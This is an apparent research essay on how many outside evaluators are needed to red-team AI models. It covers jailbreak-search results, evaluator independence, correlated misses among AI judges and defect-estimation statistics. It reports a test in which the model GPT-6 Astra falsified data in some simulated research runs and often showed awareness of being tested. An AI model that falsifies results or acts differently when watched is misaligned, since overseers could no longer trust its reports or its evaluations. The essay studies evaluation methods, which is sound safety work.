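| Queries | Over 6,500 requests | Over 6,700 prompts | Unknown |
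| Method | Red-teamers, with a lot of manual work | Manual and automated | Automated attacker |
| Tasks | Reproducing attacks on publicly documented software flaws | Cyber tasks | 24 files of flawed code and 200 questions |
| Source of tasks | Same as for earlier models | Same as for earlier models | Gray Swan's own |
| Dates and access level | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Result | No universal jailbreak; no working attack from Fable 5.1 alone | Nothing usable as a weapon | No working attacks; useful answers to 2 questions |

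Anthropic says it tested final snapshots of the model unless it specifies otherwise, but doesn't say which version of the safeguards these organisations faced.

Three organisations ran these tests, but outsiders can't count the people involved. The tests used at least two methods, manual and automated, but covered only one subject, so they add no evaluators for biological weapons or deception. Arguably only one organisation ran new tasks, because Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs repeated tasks that Anthropic had already reported on for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. Repeating tasks is useful for comparing models, but Anthropic had already had two chances to fix any problems found with these ones, so a clean result on them is weaker evidence about anything else.

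Trajectory's effort is also smaller than it sounds. Seventy-four hours is just under two weeks' work for one person. The testers made over 6,500 requests in that time, or roughly one every 41 seconds, so software probably sent most of them. The testers must have tried far fewer separate ideas, and the number of ideas matters most for finding a universal jailbreak.

### What zero findings can show

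Anthropic states that Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak, and reports none from the other two. This is decent evidence that such a jailbreak is not easy to find. Suppose a team like Trajectory would need T hours on average to find one, and is equally likely to succeed in any hour. The chance of finding nothing in 74 hours is then e^(−74/T):

| Average time to find one (T) | Chance of finding none in 74 hours |
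|---|---|
| 6 hours | About 1 in 200,000 |
| 25 hours | 5% |
| 200 hours | 69% |
| 500 hours | 86% |

UK AISI needed six hours to break GPT-5.5. If Fable 5.1 were as easy to break, Trajectory would almost certainly have succeeded, assuming its testers were as skilled. But we would expect Trajectory to fail, as it did, if a jailbreak takes 500 hours to find, which is about three months' work for one person. A criminal group could easily put in that much time, and so could the many people who try to break a popular model for fun.

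The other two organisations' results should strengthen the conclusion, but it is impossible to say by how much without knowing the hours they spent. If each had put in 74 comparable hours with different ideas, the figure in the table's 5% row would rise from 25 hours to 74. Gray Swan's questions support a narrower calculation. Its attacker failed on all 100 harmful questions (the two successes were on dual-use questions, which have both offensive and defensive uses). If those 100 are a fair sample of harmful questions, the attacker's true success rate on such questions is probably below 3%.

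The count of zero also depends on who decides what qualifies as a break. Trajectory reported 11 candidate breaks, and Anthropic rejected them all after reviewing the transcripts. In one, Fable 5.1 had found and fixed a flaw, which Anthropic's policy allows. The other ten consisted of requests that the policy also allows. Six of those ten produced no working attack, and the other four produced one only with help from a second, less capable model.

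Anthropic expects that less capable models would get comparable results unaided. This may well be right, and Anthropic could easily check by giving the weaker model the same tasks alone, but it doesn't report doing so. If the weaker model failed without Fable 5.1, Fable 5.1 contributed something to those four attacks, whether or not its answers broke any rule. Harm alone is enough to count as a defect, so a study's own judges might put the total above zero.

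Brundage and colleagues give a sensible example of a conclusion for an AAL-1 audit. It reports no evidence of a particular ability "within our three-week evaluation using API access", so the reader learns the limits of the search along with its result. Trajectory's entry comes fairly close to this standard. "No jailbreaks found by three outside testers" would fall well short, because it gives the number of testers but not how long they worked or what access they had.

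### Apollo's three days with GPT-6 Astra

Apollo Research had much less time with GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI, Apollo's testing lasted three days, and for two of them it had high-volume access to a version whose reasoning it could read. One person working around the clock for three days would work 72 hours, less than Trajectory's 74. Apollo tested a near-final version for deception and sabotage in six simulated settings.

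This was a large test by number of runs. In one setting, a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo ran another 20,000 in which the prompt explained the harm that false data would do, and Astra falsified nothing. These runs measure Astra's behaviour in that setting very precisely but provide little evidence about its behaviour in settings that Apollo had no time to build.

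Apollo found that in 41% of samples at one high effort setting, and 51% at the maximum, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested. Because of this and the short testing window, Apollo believes the low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. Astra could also have recognised the same scenarios in another 100,000 runs, so those would not have helped much, and Apollo instead needed time to write scenarios that Astra would mistake for real work.

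## Measuring how independent evaluators are

Anthropic reported that none of the three organisations that tested Fable 5.1's safeguards found a universal jailbreak. How much stronger this evidence is than a single organisation's result depends on how independent the three were, and people use "independent" in at least three senses.

### Three meanings of independence

Institutional independence concerns who chooses the evaluator, who pays it and who can stop it from publishing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as independent if evaluators can use their own judgement and report their findings without undue influence. That influence could come from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and funding. The paper also requires that evaluators can run and repeat their tests, and keep doing so over time.

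Two evaluators are informationally independent if neither has seen the other's findings, notes or attacks. They lose this independence if the developer gives one evaluator's report to the other.

Two evaluators are statistically independent if knowing that one missed a defect doesn't change the probability that the other missed it too. The Frontier Model Forum seems to mean something similar when it writes that outside assessments can add "methodological independence", since people who use different methods will probably miss different defects.

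Any of the three can hold without the other two, as in these invented pairs:

| Pair of evaluators | Institutional | Informational | Statistical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two publicly funded institutes that publish freely, share all their notes and run the same attack tool | Yes | No | No |
| Two contractors that the developer pays and can silence, that have never heard of each other, and that both work through the developer's list of requests | No | Yes | No |
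| A virologist and a security engineer on the developer's staff who compare notes every day but whose misses turn out to be unrelated | No | No | Yes |

Statistical independence matters most for escaped defects, because a defect escapes only if everyone misses it. Institutional independence matters less directly, because a contractor that can't publish its findings can still find a defect and report it to the developer. METR was in roughly this position when it tested GPT-4 and an early Claude under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to share its findings outside the labs. It later asked people not to describe that work as an audit.

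A lack of institutional independence can make evaluators miss the same defects. If five evaluators rely on one developer for access and their next contract, all five have a reason to be lenient on the subject that developer finds most awkward.

### A checklist for institutional independence

Most of the questions below come from Brundage and colleagues, who drew on financial auditing and on AEF-1, an early set of standards for outside evaluations of AI. The more questions are answered "yes", the more independent the evaluator is.

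- Did somebody other than the developer choose the evaluator?
- Is the lead evaluator free of shares in the developer, and has everybody else on the job disclosed theirs?
- Does the evaluator get only a small part of its income from this developer? Other industries often draw the line at 10% or 15% of annual fees.
- Is the payment the same whatever the result?
- Does the evaluator avoid selling the developer consulting or other services?
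- Do staff who move between the two organisations, in either direction, wait out a cooling-off period?
- Can the evaluator choose its methods, decide what counts as a failure, and widen the scope if something unexpected turns up?
- Can it keep its tests private, so that the developer can't train the model on them?
- Can it publish without the developer's consent, and say what it had to leave out?
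- Could it still test the next model after publishing a damaging report?
- Are the contract terms and any conflicts of interest public?

The question about private tests gets less attention than the others. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that most work on outside access has tried to protect the developer's secrets from the evaluator. Without some protection for the evaluator's secrets too, it is hard to fully trust its independence or its results.

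Few evaluators would do well on the question of who chooses them. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that outside testing typically happens when a developer opts in or pays for it, so the developer controls the terms. Brundage and colleagues warn that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused trouble in other industries. They also suspect that the 10% or 15% limit on income may be too strict for AI, because so few frontier developers exist.

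In September 2026 Anthropic named Accenture as its first "embedded evaluator", an outsider who works inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Accenture therefore fails the checklist on choice and other business, but it probably passes on income because it is so large. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. These pilots would do better on both payment and other business.

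Developers and evaluators still disagree about publication. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI agreed days later. But both companies were still seeking strict control on October 5, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. OpenAI told Reuters that it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek approval over whole reports, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

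Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new firms. An additional evaluator will often be a new firm, and so would start with less freedom than existing evaluators.

Governments have begun to check evaluators' independence. Under a framework that California passed in September 2026, organisations can earn an official designation by demonstrating expertise, independence and documented methods. Kalkar and colleagues note that developers don't have to use these organisations. Connecticut has a pilot programme that can select up to five such organisations.

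Government evaluators can also depend on one another. Adan and colleagues studied three joint tests by an international network of ten AI safety institutes and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. In a 2025 exercise, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran a model. Counting it as a separate evaluator would therefore overstate how many institutes could have repeated the test on their own.

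### Miss correlation and the effective number

Measuring statistical independence starts with a table of defects by evaluators, with a 1 for each defect an evaluator missed and a 0 for each one it found. In this invented table, three evaluators each miss five of ten defects:

| Defect | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
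| Evaluator B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Evaluator C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The next step is to calculate the phi coefficient (φ) for each pair, which is the ordinary correlation applied to ones and zeros. Let q_A and q_B be the shares of defects that A and B missed, and m the share that both missed:

φ = (m − q_A q_B) / √(q_A(1 − q_A) × q_B(1 − q_B))

The numerator is how much more often both evaluators missed a defect than they would have by chance. Phi is 0 if their misses are unrelated, 1 if they miss exactly the same defects, and negative if each tends to find what the other misses.

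A and B missed the same four defects out of ten, so their phi is (0.4 − 0.25)/0.25 = 0.6. A and C missed three of the same defects, as did B and C, so phi is 0.2 for each of those pairs. The mean of the three values is 0.33.

The mean phi then gives the effective number of evaluators, by a formula from survey statistics in which n is the actual number:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

If three evaluators' results have a correlation of 0.33 between each pair, their average is about as reliable as the average of 3/(1 + 2 × 0.33), or 1.8, independent results.

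Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, rewrite the formula as 1/(φ + (1 − φ)/n). As n grows, (1 − φ)/n shrinks towards zero, so the effective number of evaluators approaches a ceiling of 1/φ. With a mean φ of 0.33, a hundred evaluators would be equivalent to fewer than three independent ones.

All this assumes that every pair has roughly the same phi. One can check this by putting the phis in a matrix with ones on the diagonal and finding its largest eigenvalue, which measures how far the evaluators' misses follow a single shared pattern. The largest eigenvalue is 1 if no pair is correlated and n if all the evaluators are identical, so dividing n by it gives another estimate of the effective number. In the example it is 1.71, and 3/1.71 is 1.75, close to 1.8.

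The two estimates differ when evaluators form clusters. Suppose three of six evaluators use the same tool and miss exactly the same defects, while the other three are unrelated to them and to each other. The mean phi is 0.2, so the formula gives an effective number of 3. The largest eigenvalue is 3, so the check gives 2. The group actually contains four distinct evaluators, which is clear from the individual pairs.

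The table must also include defects that every evaluator missed, like 1, 2 and 3 above. Researchers can wait for these to turn up after release or plant some beforehand, but the evaluators' reports won't contain them. If we drop those three columns, the mean phi falls to −0.17 and the effective number rises to 4.5. Three evaluators with a serious shared blind spot would then appear to be worth more than three independent ones.

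Ten defects is also far too few for a reliable estimate, because a phi of 0.2 could easily arise by chance. In one study of AI judges, described below, the effective number stabilized only after about 200 items. Few releases will have that many known defects, so researchers will probably have to combine several releases tested by the same evaluators.

### AI judges that make the same mistakes

Some good measurements of phi come from using panels of AI judges, like those that score attacks, to grade other kinds of text. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer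 as correct.

The mean phi across the 36 pairs of judges was 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The eigenvalue check gave almost the same result (9/4.17 = 2.16). At that mean phi, adding more judges could not raise the figure above 1/0.391, or 2.56, and the panel was already near that limit. Five judges were equivalent to 1.96 independent ones on average, and the other four added only 0.22.

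Kohli also simulated a panel whose judges had the same error rates as the real ones but erred independently. Its majority vote was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the real panel and 71.8% for the best single judge. All nine real judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when the real panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9% of the time.

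Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. The mean phi was about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step made things slightly worse, raising the mean phi to 0.456.

People did better. Kohli repeated the test on two more sets of items and estimated the effective number for human annotators on all three:

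| Set of items | Nine AI judges | Ten human labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (the main set) | 2.18 | 5.79 |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 4.78 |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 4.03 |

The human figures are for ten labels per item and the AI figures are for nine judges, so the columns aren't quite comparable. By the same formula, nine human labels would be equivalent to about 5.5, 4.6 and 3.9 independent labels, which is still clearly more than the figures for nine AI judges.

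The comparison favors people, though. The correct answer was whichever answer most people gave, so a mistake that most people made would count as correct. Kohli also drew the ten labels at random from each item's pool of answers instead of following particular annotators from one item to the next, which hides any habits two annotators share.

Hossain and colleagues asked judges which of two answers was better. Their main panel had ten judges, made by giving five small open-weight models two styles of prompt each. The mean phi was 0.206, so the ten were worth 3.51. (They also report a figure of 6.74, but this counts how many different patterns the errors form and isn't an effective number in the sense used here.) They then tried several ways of making judges differ:

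- Changing the prompt style made no difference on the main set of questions. Judges with the same style had a mean phi of 0.206, and judges with different styles had 0.205.
- Changing the model family had no consistent effect. Judges from the same family were less alike than judges from different families on one set of questions, by 0.08, and more alike on another, by 0.19.
- Changing the random seed used in training did little. Two versions of one model that differed only in seed had a phi of 0.36 to 0.39, and adding the second version raised the effective number by just 0.11.

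More capable judges shared even more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their mean phi was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. Six leading models were equivalent to 1.88 independent judges, and adding five small models raised this to 3.83. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges alone, so the added independence did not make up for the weaker judges' lower accuracy.

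Using many more judges doesn't solve the problem either. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on the same three kinds of task as Kohli and found that they were equivalent to between 1.97 and 2.23 independent judges. Reordering the answer options changed some answers, but the judges mostly stayed as correlated as before.

Li and colleagues also show that the effective number of judges depends on the panel's purpose. When they measured how well the panel reproduced the full spread of human opinion, instead of just the majority answer, the same 32 judges were equivalent to 2.30 to 3.75 people. A third measure, of how varied the judges' errors were, gave 4.24 to 6.50. In a panel of the most accurate judges, some duplicated each other, and replacing one or two of these raised the effective number on the third measure by 25% to 56% and slightly improved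 accuracy.

### From judges to searchers

Unlike these judges, who vote on items they are given, red-teamers have to search for defects and may miss one by never looking in the right place.

Panel votes and red-teaming results also combine differently. Kohli's nine-member panel became more accurate when it lost any one of six particular members, because bad votes can outvote good ones. In red-teaming, one reproducible jailbreak is enough, so adding another searcher can't undo what the others found. There is no particular reason to expect red-teamers to have a phi of 0.391, and human red-teamers with different training could easily have a much lower one.

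The judge studies apply fairly directly when evaluators use AI judges to score their attacks. Even if three evaluators use judges from different companies, they may overlook many of the same successful attacks.

Phi itself works for searchers as well as for judges. Take two searchers who each miss a share q of the defects. Rearranging the definition of phi gives the share that both miss:

both miss = q² + φq(1 − q)

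If two searchers each miss half of the defects and their misses are unrelated, together they miss 25%. If the correlation between their misses (φ) is 0.391, together they miss 0.25 + 0.391 × 0.25, or 35%. Adding the second searcher then cuts the missed share from 50% to 35% instead of to 25%, which is about three fifths of the reduction from an independent searcher. This proportion is 1 − φ for any miss rate the two searchers share.

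The table below borrows its phi values from the judge studies, for illustration only:

| Each searcher misses | Both miss, φ = 0 | φ = 0.206 | φ = 0.391 | φ = 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 7% | 10% | 13% |
| 50% | 25% | 30% | 35% | 39% |
| 80% | 64% | 67% | 70% | 73% |

Correlation between two searchers increases undiscovered defects by the largest proportion when both searchers are good. If each misses 20% of defects, they would leave 4% undiscovered if they were independent. At a phi of 0.391 they leave 10%, about two and a half times as many. If each misses 80%, the same phi makes little difference, and improving the searchers would help more than making them more independent.

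The effective number describes averages, so treating it as a count of searchers instead of using the formula can give the wrong answer. For the six evaluators with three identical members, it was 3. If each evaluator misses half the defects, three independent searchers would together miss 12.5%. But the group contains four distinct searchers, who together miss only about 6%.

Phi can also make a useless evaluator look useful when two evaluators differ in skill. Suppose A misses 20% of defects, and B misses those same defects plus others, 50% in all. B adds nothing, since A finds everything that B finds. But their phi is only (0.2 − 0.1)/0.2 = 0.5, because phi can't reach 1 unless both miss the same share of defects. The share of A's misses that B finds, which is zero here, is a better guide to whether to hire B.

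With three or more searchers, the phi for each pair isn't enough to work out how many defects all the searchers miss, because that also depends on how much harder some defects are to find than others.

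## Predicting what one more evaluator will find

A developer with two evaluators that is considering a third needs to predict how many defects the third would find that the first two missed. The simplest prediction uses a single number, the chance that an evaluator finds a given defect. It tends to overestimate how many defects the first few evaluators will find, because it treats all defects as equally hard to find. Evaluators here are again organisations. Some of the studies below counted individual people or automated runs instead, but the arithmetic is the same.

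### The simple model

Suppose every evaluator has the same chance p of finding any given defect, and their results are independent. One evaluator misses a defect with probability 1 − p, two both miss it with probability (1 − p)², and n all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. If the model has N defects, the expected number that n evaluators find between them is

found = N × (1 − (1 − p)^n)

Each new evaluator finds a share p of the defects that earlier evaluators missed. If p is 0.5, the first evaluator finds half the defects, the second a quarter and the third an eighth.

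Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted this formula to 11 studies of usability testing, which looks for places where software confuses people. It matched the results closely. At the average p of 0.31, five evaluators find 84% of the problems. But p depended heavily on the evaluators' expertise. On one telephone banking system, it was 0.21 for people with no special training, 0.38 for usability specialists, and 0.58 for specialists who also knew that kind of system.

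Nielsen and Landauer also used the formula to decide when to stop hiring evaluators. In their example of a medium-large project, the software has 41 problems, finding one is worth $15,000, and each extra evaluator costs $600. The 16th evaluator would find only about a twentieth of a problem on average, which is worth about $730. The 17th would find about $500 worth, less than the evaluator costs, so the developer should stop at 16. By the same reasoning, if an undetected defect could do enormous damage, it can be worth hiring an evaluator who will probably find nothing.

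### When some defects are harder to find

Nielsen and Landauer knew that some problems are easier to find than others, but argued that one average p would still work because independent streams of random events add up to another stream of the same kind. That is true of the total number of reports, but not of the number of different problems found, because five reports of the same easy problem count as only one problem.

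Suppose a model has 100 defects, 50 easy to find and 50 hard. Each evaluator finds each easy defect with probability 0.9 and each hard defect with probability 0.1, so the average detection probability is 0.5.

| Evaluators | Left, using the average p | Actually left | Found by the last evaluator, using the average p | Actually found by the last evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
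| 2 | 25 | 41 | 25 | 9 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 36.5 | 12.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 29.5 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 17.4 | 0.1 | 1.9 |

The first evaluator finds 45 of the easy defects and 5 of the hard ones. The second can find at most 5 more easy ones, and again finds only a tenth of the hard ones. After three evaluators, almost all the remaining defects are hard. It would take 27 evaluators to reduce the number remaining to 3.1, which the simple model predicts after five.

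The simple model overstates how much the second, third and fourth evaluators add, and understates how much each evaluator adds from the fifth onwards. A developer who relied on the average would stop after five, believing that about three defects remained and that a sixth evaluator would find one or two of them. In fact, about 30 would remain, and the sixth evaluator would find three. Unequal difficulty therefore makes a second evaluator less useful than the simple model predicts, but it can also justify hiring a sixth.

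Even Nielsen and Landauer's data suggest that some problems were much harder to find than others. In one study, 15 people tried an office suite and ran into 145 problems, but 76 of these affected only one person each.

### Why evaluators who never talk miss the same defects

The mathematics behind this comes from safety-critical software. Engineers sometimes have several teams write the same program separately, run all the versions at once, and use the majority's output. This works very well if the versions fail independently, and people used to assume they would if the teams never communicated.

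Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this doesn't follow. Their argument carries over to evaluators. Let q be the chance that an evaluator misses a particular defect, which is high for hard defects and low for easy ones. Two evaluators who work separately both miss that defect with probability q². Averaging q² over all the defects gives

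both miss = (average q)² + variance of q

The first term is the share of defects that both evaluators would miss if their misses were independent. The variance can't be negative, so two evaluators with the same strengths will together miss at least that share, and exactly that share only if every defect is equally hard. In the 100-defect example, the average q is 0.5 and the variance is 0.4² = 0.16. The pair therefore misses 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41 of the defects, which matches the 41 in the table. Their miss correlation is 0.64, even though neither has seen the other's work, because a defect that one evaluator misses is probably hard, so the other has probably missed it too.

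The effect can be large. Eckhardt and Lee considered programs that each fail on about 2 inputs in 10,000. For a majority vote to fail less than once in a billion, it would take 5 versions if they failed independently, but 17 if some inputs were harder than others. However, Eckhardt and Lee had to assume the spread of difficulty because nobody had measured it.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment, with coding agents instead of students writing the programs. They ran 48 programs on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Ron and colleagues traced many of these joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Taking the majority of three programs still cut the average number of failures from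 387 to 131.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with 12 AI models and 224 programming problems. Groups of three programs achieved 43% of the improvement in reliability that independent failures would have given, and groups of five achieved 44%. When one model wrote every program in the group, the figure was below 30%. Writing programs differs from finding defects in a model, but evaluators who delegate the search to AI agents should probably expect something similar.

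### Using different methods

Eckhardt and Lee's result assumes that all the evaluators find the same things hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this assumption and let teams use deliberately different methods. For two evaluators A and B, the formula becomes

both miss = (average q of A) × (average q of B) + covariance of the two

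The covariance is positive if A and B struggle with the same defects, and negative if the defects A finds hard tend to be easy for B. With a negative covariance, two evaluators together miss fewer defects than they would if they were independent.

Suppose that in the 100-defect example, B finds the defects that are hard for A with probability 0.9 and the ones that are easy for A with probability 0.1. Either evaluator alone would leave 50 defects. Together they would miss any given defect with probability 0.9 × 0.1, so they would leave 9, compared with 25 for two independent evaluators and 41 for two copies of A. Real evaluators won't be such perfect opposites, but the number of defects left can depend heavily on whom a developer hires second.

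In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) applied both results to finding faults and illustrated them with an experiment on railway signalling software. Computer science students looked for 16 planted faults. Of those whose results counted, 27 read the code and 36 tested it. The two groups had trouble with different faults. For example, 15% of the readers and 94% of the testers missed one fault, while 81% of the readers and 28% of the testers missed another.

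From these rates, Littlewood and colleagues calculated how many faults different pairs would leave:

| Pair | Faults left |
|---|---|
| Two readers | 24.4% |
| Two testers | 30.6% |
| One of each | 18.9% |

The mixed pair did slightly better than the 20.6% that independence would predict. Testers were the weaker group on their own, so anyone hiring on individual results alone would have picked a second reader. Sixteen faults is a small sample, but the mixed pair also came out ahead on each of the two programs separately, including one where the covariance was slightly positive.

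They also proved that if two applications of method A would work exactly as well as two of method B, one of each works better than two of either. With more than two equally good methods, spreading the effort over them as evenly as possible works best. The rule can fail if the methods aren't equally good. A newcomer with an original approach but very little skill may add less than a competent evaluator who repeats an earlier method.

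### Unequal difficulty in AI red-teaming

Difficulty seems to vary a lot in AI red-teaming too. In September 2025 the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box ran a ten-day contest with 11 tasks, such as getting a chatbot to reveal protected data. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 217 players solved at least one task. Of these, 213 (98%) solved the first task and 74 (34%) solved the last. The numbers for the other nine tasks fell in between.

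The average solve rate over the 11 tasks was 74%, so the simple model predicts that three players picked at random would leave 1.7% of the tasks unsolved. Using each task's own solve rate instead gives 4.2%, about two and a half times as many. The last task accounts for more than 60% of that 4.2%.

The gap between the first and last tasks is due partly to difficulty and partly to how few players tried the last one. Only 170 did, and 44% of them solved it. Skill also mattered a great deal. Of the 124 players who solved at least ten tasks overall, 73 solved the last one, compared with 1 of the other 93. For a hard defect, who the next evaluator is may therefore matter more than how many have already been hired. The contest was easier than release testing in one respect, because the players knew that every task had a solution.

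Automated tools can have a more extreme problem, in that they may be unable to find some defects at all. In *Large Empirical Case Study*, Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026) ran an automated attacker against GPT-4o-mini up to 100 times, changing only the random seed. Twenty runs found four types of successful attack. Extending this to 100 runs brought the total to 54 successful attacks but added no new type. If the tool cannot find a type, p is zero, and the probability of missing it, (1 − 0)^n, is 1 however large n gets. This was a small study of an old model, and a better tool might have found a fifth type.

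Estimates of p also go out of date. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. The attackers' success rate dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. If this carries over to whole evaluations, a developer that estimates p from its last release will overestimate what the same evaluators will find in its next one, unless their tools have improved as fast as the model has.

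### Dividing a fixed budget

So far each new evaluator has brought extra hours. A developer with a fixed budget has to take those hours from its existing evaluators, and each organisation spends some of its hours getting access, learning the system and setting up its tools. If the developer pays for 120 hours and each organisation needs 20 to start up, one organisation has 100 productive hours, three share 60, and five share 20. Each of the five then has four hours, which is less than UK AISI needed to break GPT-5.5.

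Whether splitting the budget is worthwhile depends on what stops an evaluator from finding more defects. Suppose each organisation is unable to find half of the defects, and takes 20 hours on average to find each of the others. The third column below gives the share of defects missed if all the organisations have the same blind spots, and the fourth if their blind spots are unrelated. The last column also assumes unrelated blind spots, but with an average of 100 hours per defect instead of 20.

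| Organisations | Productive hours each | Same blind spots | Unrelated blind spots | Unrelated, slow to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50% | 50% | 68% |
| 2 | 40 | 51% | 32% | 70% |
| 3 | 20 | 52% | 32% | 75% |
| 4 | 10 | 57% | 42% | 82% |
| 5 | 4 | 68% | 62% | 91% |

If the organisations all have the same blind spots, splitting the budget only wastes hours on start-up. If their blind spots are unrelated, two or three organisations are much better than one, because a single organisation finds nearly everything it can in about the first 40 hours and very little in the next 60. Five are still too many, since start-up takes most of the budget. When defects are slow to find, one organisation is the best choice despite its blind spots, because it is still finding new defects when the budget runs out.

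Adding a newcomer therefore helps if it would find more defects in 20 hours than the current evaluator would find in its last 40. It would do so if the current evaluator is running out of ideas and the newcomer has different ones. This assumes that evaluators work equally hard whether or not they know that others are checking, which may not be true.

Some evidence suggests that individual searchers run out of ideas. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), a study of bug bounty programmes, found that one person's chance of finding another new bug in the same programme falls sharply as they continue. It attributes this to each researcher's skills and habits of mind, which limit where they look. The drop is probably less steep for organisations, because they can assign different staff.

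In software testing, Mäntylä, Petersen and Pfahl (2012) studied the same trade-off in *How many individuals to use in a QA task*, treating it as an optimisation problem with a fixed total effort. Mäntylä and Itkonen summarise the result in *More Testers*: the best number of people depends on how quickly testers find each defect and on the size of the budget. No single number of evaluators is therefore right for every release. A larger budget will usually justify more evaluators, because each evaluator's start-up time takes a smaller share of it.

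Automated tools need almost no setup, so dividing the time between several runs should work better than one long run. Bhatt and colleagues compared one 180-second run of their basic tool, which found no successful attacks, with three 60-second runs, which found three attacks of two types. An enhanced version of the tool found five attacks in a single 180-second run, all of the same type. These results may well be due to luck, because only one of the three short runs found anything, and in another of their tests, changing only the random seed moved the number of alerts from 0 to 16.

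### From finding defects to reducing harm

Everything above counts defects found, whether or not they were fixed. When Littlewood and colleagues calculated reliability, they assumed that every fault found is removed. This is optimistic even for ordinary software, where programmers can usually find the faulty line. Nielsen and Landauer noted that changing a design often introduces new problems, and partly for that reason recommended several small rounds of testing over one exhaustive round.

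A rough correction is to multiply the number of newly found defects by the share of fixes that work, then subtract the defects that the fixes introduce. In the 100-defect example, the second evaluator found 9 new defects. If the developer tries to fix all 9, succeeds with 80% of them, and introduces one new defect for every five attempts, the released model has 7.2 − 1.8 = 5.4 fewer defects. If only half the fixes worked and every second attempt introduced a new defect, the number of defects would not change. Developers can check how well the fixes worked by testing again, but that takes hours from the same budget.

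The harm also depends on who encounters the remaining defects. The defects that evaluators find easily may also be the ones that ordinary users encounter most often. Suppose each easy defect in the example comes up nine times as often as each hard one, and all the fixes work. After the first evaluator, half the defects remain, but users encounter defects only 18% as often as they would have without any evaluation. This falls to 9% after the second evaluator and only to about 7% after the third, so a developer worried mainly about everyday use could reasonably stop at two.

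An attacker, unlike an evaluator, needs to find only one defect. Suppose five evaluators have tested the model, the developer has fixed everything they found, and about 30 hard defects remain. An attacker no better than one of the evaluators has a 0.1 probability of finding each defect, and about a 95% chance of finding at least one. After ten evaluators, that chance is still 83%. A few more evaluators of the same kind would therefore do little to stop attackers, and the developer would do better to look for an evaluator who can easily find the hard defects.

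## Estimating how many defects remain from the overlap between evaluators

In the 100-defect example, we knew how many defects the evaluators had missed because we made up the total. A real developer has only the evaluators' reports. In this section, an evaluator is any person or organisation that searches separately and submits its own list. If two evaluators find mostly the same defects, there are probably few left to find, but if their lists barely overlap, there are probably many more. Capture-recapture uses this overlap to estimate how many defects remain.

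### From fish to software

Biologists developed the method to count animals that they couldn't see all at once. The Danish biologist C. G. Johannes Petersen used it on plaice in 1896. You catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and return later to catch some more. If half of the second catch carries a mark, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish. With n₁ fish in the first catch, n₂ in the second, and m fish that turn up in both, the estimate is

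total = n₁ × n₂ / m

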